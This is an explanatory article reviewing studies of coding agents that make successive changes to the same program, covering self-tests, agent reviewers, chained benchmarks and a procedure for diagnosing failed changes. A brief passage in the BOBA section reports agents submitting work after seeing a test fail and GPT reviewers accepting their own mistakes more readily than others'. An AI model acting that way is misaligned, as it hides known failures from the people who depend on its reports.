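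A bigger difference is what the researchers measured. Mohammadi and colleagues counted how often agents chose the better of two coding forms, and found that a document made a very large difference. The two experiments on convention files counted only whether patches passed their tests, so a file could make every patch fit the project better without changing the resolve rate. Acceptance by maintainers would be a fairer measure, but there is little evidence on it. Farrag cites one study in which adding a file raised the share of merged pull requests in some projects and lowered it in others.

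For the shop, a useful convention file could be three lines long:

```
Send every message to another program through publish().
Put discounts in the discounts file, never in order_total().
Never delete an order. Change its status instead.
```

An agent that has read only part of the code could miss any of these rules, and none of them takes many tokens to state. A programmer can also check the first rule automatically with a short script that reports an error if `requests.post` appears anywhere outside the file that defines `publish`. The script resembles the hidden ones in *Needle in the Repo*, but the agent can run it and correct the patch before anyone reviews it.

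## Checking the change and building the next one on it

Coding agents nearly always test a change before they hand it over, but their tests can repeat their own misunderstanding. Suppose an agent adds cancellations to the invented shop without reading the warehouse program, and guesses that the message needs the title `order_cancelled`. It then writes this test:

```
def test_cancelling_tells_the_warehouse():
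    cancel_order(order)
    assert last_message.title == "order_cancelled"
```

The test passes, and the warehouse ships the parcel anyway. A month later, somebody asks for a way to cancel single items. A new agent finds the title in the shop's code, along with a passing test for it, and reuses the title. Its change agrees with the surrounding program, which is now wrong. If a third agent corrected the title, the old test would fail.

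### Tests and reviews that miss the mistake

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured whether changes that pass an agent's own tests are more likely to be correct. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, gives an agent a series of requests for the same program and grades each change with hidden tests. The agents ran tests before submitting 97 percent of their 55,487 changes. Overall, 8.6 percent of the changes failed the hidden tests for the request. Changes that had just passed the agent's own test run failed almost as often, at 8.3 percent.

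A final passing run is very weak evidence that a change is correct, though testing still helps because agents use failing tests to repair mistakes before they submit. In a separate sample of 300 failed changes, at least 43 agents saw a test fail and submitted their work anyway, and the same test later failed in the hidden tests.

Agents' tests can also reject correct code. When four models wrote tests from the request alone, the developers' correct solution passed those tests only 30 to 56 percent of the time.

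Having a second agent review a change does not reliably catch mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review 2,180 changes each, half of them correct and half wrong, and let them write and run tests. The reviewers were right 53 percent of the time, when guessing would have scored 50. Claude Opus 5.5 did best but still accepted 77 percent of the wrong changes. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40 percent of them, but it also rejected 58 percent of the correct ones. The three GPT models were much more lenient with their own mistakes, accepting 68 to 82 percent of them compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models' mistakes.

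The 53 percent probably understates how well agents review ordinary code. Each wrong change had already got past the agent that wrote it, so the sample contained few obvious mistakes. Some of the changes counted as wrong may have been correct. When a model rechecked the benchmark's failures, it attributed about one in six to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

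### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. A language model wrote each request from the tests the developers had added, and the developers' own code passes every hidden test at every step. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, working on the program as it left it after the previous request, and nobody tells it whether its earlier work was correct. A chain counts as complete if the final program passes all the hidden tests, even if the agent broke something earlier and then repaired it.

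Ten models, all running in mini-SWE-agent, completed 51 percent of the chains on average. These are the results of their first attempts:

| Model | Requests completed | Chains completed | Chains completed with no failure along the way | Chains completed with outside messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.8% | 55.7% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 60.7% | 51.1% | 69.6% |
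| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 51.1% | 36.1% | 53.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 46.4% | 38.2% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.7% | 32.5% | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 38.2% | 27.5% | 44.6% |
| Average of all ten | 74.1% | 50.6% | 38.5% | 59.4% |

(The outside messages told the agent when a request had failed. The next part describes them.)

The paper gives two different success rates for single requests. Its abstract reports 95 percent without defining the rate. That figure best matches a separate experiment in which agents carried out one request on the developers' code and succeeded about 94 percent of the time. The 66 to 84 percent in the table covers requests inside the chains and counts an unrepaired failure again at every later request. If an agent breaks something at request 5 and never repairs it, requests 6 to 20 all count as failures, even if the agent fulfills them. Agents made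 a new mistake at only 8.6 percent of requests.

Even a low error rate adds up over 20 requests. If h is the chance that a request causes a chain's first failure, then:

share of chains with no failure = (1 − h)^20

For Claude Opus 5.5, h was about 2.8 percent. The formula predicts that 57 percent of its chains would have no failure, and 56 percent had none.

In 44 percent of the chains' first failures, the agent had broken something that used to work, usually its own work from an earlier request. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had to add three decorators to cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Decorators are labels placed above a function to give it extra behaviour. Each one had to register a command when used alone, and the agent got this right.

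The next request was to let programmers combine all three decorators on one function. In its new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators had only just appeared in the project's history. It concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned them, so two of them no longer registered a command when used alone. All 41 tests it ran for this part of the program passed, because the tests for the earlier request were hidden. Agents sometimes overwrite correct code within a single task too, but here the agent also no longer had the conversation that explained why the code was there.

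Agents seldom repaired such damage. Of the tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27 percent ever passed again.

In an ordinary project, developers usually keep the tests for earlier requests in the repository. When Cuadron and Gupta kept them there, two models' success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points. Part of that gain may have come from names the tests revealed.

BOBA-Bench is easier than much real maintenance in some respects. Half the projects had fewer than about 425 lines of code when their first chain began, so agents had little to search. The requests were also detailed, with a median of 493 words, and named the functions that the hidden tests would call. The failures are therefore less likely to come from function names the request left out or files the agent could not find.

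### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta then repeated the chains, this time telling the agent whenever one of the first 19 requests failed outside verification. They didn't give the reason, and the agent had one chance to repair the program before the next request. The share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 percent. A chain could include several of these messages, so the increase is the effect of checking each of those 19 requests rather than of a single warning.

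GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and GPT-5.6 Sol only 1. For three of the ten models, the gain could be due to chance. The repairs also added 3 to 9 points to the share of chains in which an agent broke working behaviour, perhaps because each repair began in a new conversation and the agent had to work out again what the code did.

Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating a message that left them out. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17 percent of its failures after one message that didn't name the tests, 29 percent after up to four such messages, and 45 percent after a single message that did name them.

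The messages came from the hidden tests, so they were more reliable than messages from a person would be. Cuadron and Gupta also tried sending false alarms. Rejecting one in ten correct changes made no clear difference to the share of chains completed, but rejecting half of them erased Claude Opus 5.5's whole gain.

A person can often do this kind of check without writing a test. The shop's owner could cancel one trial order and see whether the warehouse stops packing it. It is best to do this before asking for the next change, because afterwards the mistake may be in two places.

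### The same task on two versions of a program

A later request may fail because it is difficult or because of the existing code it builds on. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by giving agents each task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code the agent itself had written for the earlier tasks.

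The SWE-Maintain benchmark has 100 episodes, each consisting of three successive changes, drawn from 50 Python projects. Five systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, attempted them with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of results for the second and third changes.

Agents resolved 5.6 percentage points fewer of these tasks when building on their own code than when building on the developers' code. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points, with 33.6 percent resolved on the developers' code and 19.6 percent on the agents' own. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

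A mistake in one change can spread to the next, as happened in python_unidiff, a library that reads patches. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function that accepts a patch as text. Its version lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the library accept text as well. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it read the faulty function, copied the same method and failed again.

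Pan and colleagues then divided the 1,996 pairs by whether the agent's own code passed the earlier tests before the new task began:

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | All tests passed afterwards, on the developers' code | All tests passed afterwards, on the agent's own code | Gap on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passed earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

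The 1.9 percent is partly a result of the scoring, since the agent would have had to repair an old failure that nobody had mentioned. The 7.6-point gap is more informative because it covers only the new task. When the agent's code passed the earlier tests, the small differences that remained could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from failures that agents leave behind, rather than from code that is harder to work with.

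Such failures were common because most systems solved only 41 to 53 percent of the first tasks. Only some were hidden mistakes like the one in python_unidiff. In 28 percent of the failures, the agent had produced no valid change, so the next task started without the earlier feature. Another 26 percent involved missing names or functions with the wrong inputs. The instructions had a median length of 24 words, so some of these agents may have written reasonable code under a different name. But even when the inherited code ran and gave wrong results, agents solved 4.4 percentage points fewer of the new tasks.

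Cuadron and Gupta made a similar comparison for three models. The models failed 22 to 29 percent of requests that followed an undetected failure, and 6 to 14 percent of the same requests when working on the developers' code instead. The difference was 9 percentage points for Claude Fable 5, which could be due to chance, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3.

### Agent-written code that passed the existing tests

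Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a cost even when the agent's code had passed the existing tests. Their method, CodeThread, starts with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It works in three steps:

1. Empty the functions that the task concerns, leaving only their first lines, and have an agent write them again.
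2. Keep the new versions only if they pass the project's existing tests and do not already solve the task.
3. Have the same model attempt the task twice, once with the developers' functions and once with the agent's.

The agent's functions led to lower resolve rates in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. On the 406 tasks that could be compared across all four models, the average drop was about 5.5 points. It was almost 10 points for GLM 4.7, about 6 each for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5, and zero for GPT-5. Each model ran only once per version, so the results for individual benchmarks are uncertain, especially for FeatBench, where only 16 tasks were comparable.

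To find the reason, Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which a model succeeded on only one of the two versions. How the rewritten functions checked their inputs and handled errors predicted which version the model would succeed on. When the agent's version differed from the developers' in this respect, the odds that the model would succeed only on the developers' version were 1.83 times as high. The complexity of the functions did not predict the outcome.

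In the shop, for example, the function that refunds an order might stop with an error if the order has no recorded payment. An agent that rewrites the function might make it return zero instead, and every existing test could still pass. If the accountant then asks for a list of failed refunds, the obvious solution is to record each error, but the list would stay empty because the rewritten function never produces an error.

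This mechanism explains only part of the gap. A language model that examined the failures on agent-written code could link the failing test to such a difference in only 20.6 percent of the cases it judged. Patel and colleagues do not identify the cause of most of the others.

### Why the findings differ

All three studies compare the same kind of model on human-written and agent-written code, but they differ in what the agent's code had to pass first:

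| Study | Models | Tests the agent's code had passed | Comparisons | Difference when building on agent-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 2, in five systems | Hidden tests for each earlier change | 647 pairs | +2.3 points, could be due to chance |
| Cuadron and Gupta | 11 | Hidden tests for each earlier request | 283 to 332 starting points per model | −3.6 to +0.8 points, depending on the model |
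| Patel and colleagues | 4 | The project's existing tests | 406 tasks per model | About −10 to 0 points, depending on the model |

CodeThread is probably the most sensitive to small differences in the code, because the next task always concerns the functions the agent rewrote. In SWE-Maintain, only 61 percent of the later tasks involve a file that an earlier task changed. CodeThread also relies on the project's existing tests, which may never give the rewritten function a bad input. The other two studies used tests for the specific behaviour the agent had to add.

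Selection may hide some problems in those two studies. An agent's code passes all the earlier tests more often when the work is easy, and easy work leaves less room for subtle faults. Cuadron and Gupta let agents retry each request until it passed, but at least 40 of the 140 projects still dropped out for every model. Agents then succeeded on about 94 percent of the next requests, so even if their code had a weakness, it could cause few failures.

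The results also depend on the model. CodeThread tested older models than BOBA-Bench did, and GPT-5 showed no overall drop while GLM 4.7 showed a large one. Three of the eleven newer models in Cuadron and Gupta's comparison still did measurably worse on their own verified code, by about 3 to 4 points. Nobody has run the newest models through CodeThread's design, which would show whether the remaining difference comes from the models or the method.

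A case from SWE-Maintain shows that a change can pass its tests and still cause failures later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, in which some older names no longer exist. The developers defined those names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only in the function the task concerned. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code relied on the developers' definitions, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version during an unrelated task.

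The two explanations are compatible because they can involve different mistakes. Existing tests could have caught an undetected failure if the agent had been able to run them, but a changed error or a narrow repair may be a mistake that no test covers yet. Undetected failures have the larger and better-established effect in these experiments. The size of the other effect depends heavily on the model and on how closely the next task relates to the same code.

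### Structure over longer series of changes

METR (2025) found that even single patches that worked were often not easy to use as they stood. SlopCodeBench tests agents that repeatedly extend their own programs. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages, and each new stage can expose a poor earlier decision. For instance, a code search tool that only matches patterns of characters needs a complete redesign if a later stage requires it to recognise the structure of the code.

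The structure of the agents' programs deteriorated in 80 percent of the runs, and their code became more verbose in about 90 percent. The agents' code was 2.2 times as verbose as the code in 48 open-source Python projects. The human code in 20 of those projects, which were tracked over time, did not decline in this way. Asking agents for better code improved the first version, but the code still got worse afterward.

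Cuadron and Gupta compare scores, the newest of which cover 15 models. GPT-5.5 did best under the strict rule, solving 14.8 percent of the stages. The best score for stages considered in isolation was 28.1 percent. The five leading models were too close to rank with confidence. GPT-5.5 is older than all the GPT models in BOBA-Bench, so current models may score higher.

It is unclear how much this decline contributes to later failures. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Patel and colleagues found that the complexity of the agent's earlier code predicted failure on the next task. Their experiments covered only two or three changes, and poor structure might take longer to cause trouble. But in BOBA-Bench, five models did about as well after an agent had completed 14 verified requests as after the developers had completed 14. Badly structured code can still slow human programmers down a great deal,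 which none of these experiments measured.

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the series to 100 change requests for a small server program and counts how many an agent can handle before it fails. BOBA-Bench also shows what happens after an agent makes a mistake.

### Diagnosing a failed change

A person who receives a wrong change can often narrow down the cause by repeating the task under slightly different conditions. They should first restore the repository to its state before the change and run its tests. If some already fail, the problem may predate the agent's work. Each new run should start from this restored version, in a new conversation, so that the agent cannot copy its earlier mistake.

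It also helps to repeat the original request unchanged a few times. Agents in BOBA-Bench completed 51 percent of the chains on an average attempt, but 71 percent at least once in eight attempts. If the agent sometimes succeeds with the same request, a single success after adding a fact is weak evidence that the fact helped.

The person can then follow three steps. In the shop, the failed change might be the cancellation feature that sends the wrong title to the warehouse.

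1. **Supply the suspected missing fact.** Add one sentence to the request, such as "The warehouse acts on messages titled `order_void`", and leave the rest unchanged. If the agent now succeeds consistently, it probably lacked the fact or overlooked it. The record of the files it read in the failed run can help to tell these apart. If it never opened the warehouse program, it may not have known the title. If it did, the sentence may only have drawn attention to something already in its context window. If the agent still fails, that fact alone was not enough, but others may be missing.

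2. **Restate the request.** Describe the wanted behaviour in full, with an example: "If Ana cancels an order that has not shipped, refund her, keep the order and stop the warehouse from packing it." Keep the fact from the first step. If the agent now succeeds, the original request probably left something out or was unclear. However, a fuller request can also direct the agent to the right code. Rewording the original without adding information is a useful comparison. If that works too, the agent already had enough information, and the wording affected how it used it. If neither version works, the request may still be unclear in a way its writer has not noticed.

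3. **Inspect the edit.** Compare the new code with the facts and the restated request. If the request gives the title `order_void` and the agent still writes `order_cancelled`, the model failed to use what it had, though the edit does not show why. If the title is right but the function also deletes the order, the agent has ignored the restated request. If the code agrees with everything in the request, the person should look for a missing fact elsewhere in the program or a mistake in the test itself.

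Claude Opus 5.5 left more than half of its failures unrepaired even when it knew which tests had failed. In some of those cases, it might have written the right code if it had also known what the tests expected, which a test's name may not reveal.

Once the change works, the person should add a test that would have caught the mistake. For the shop, the test should send the message to the warehouse program's own code and check that packing stops. A test that only looks for a particular title would pass even if its author was wrong about which title is correct.
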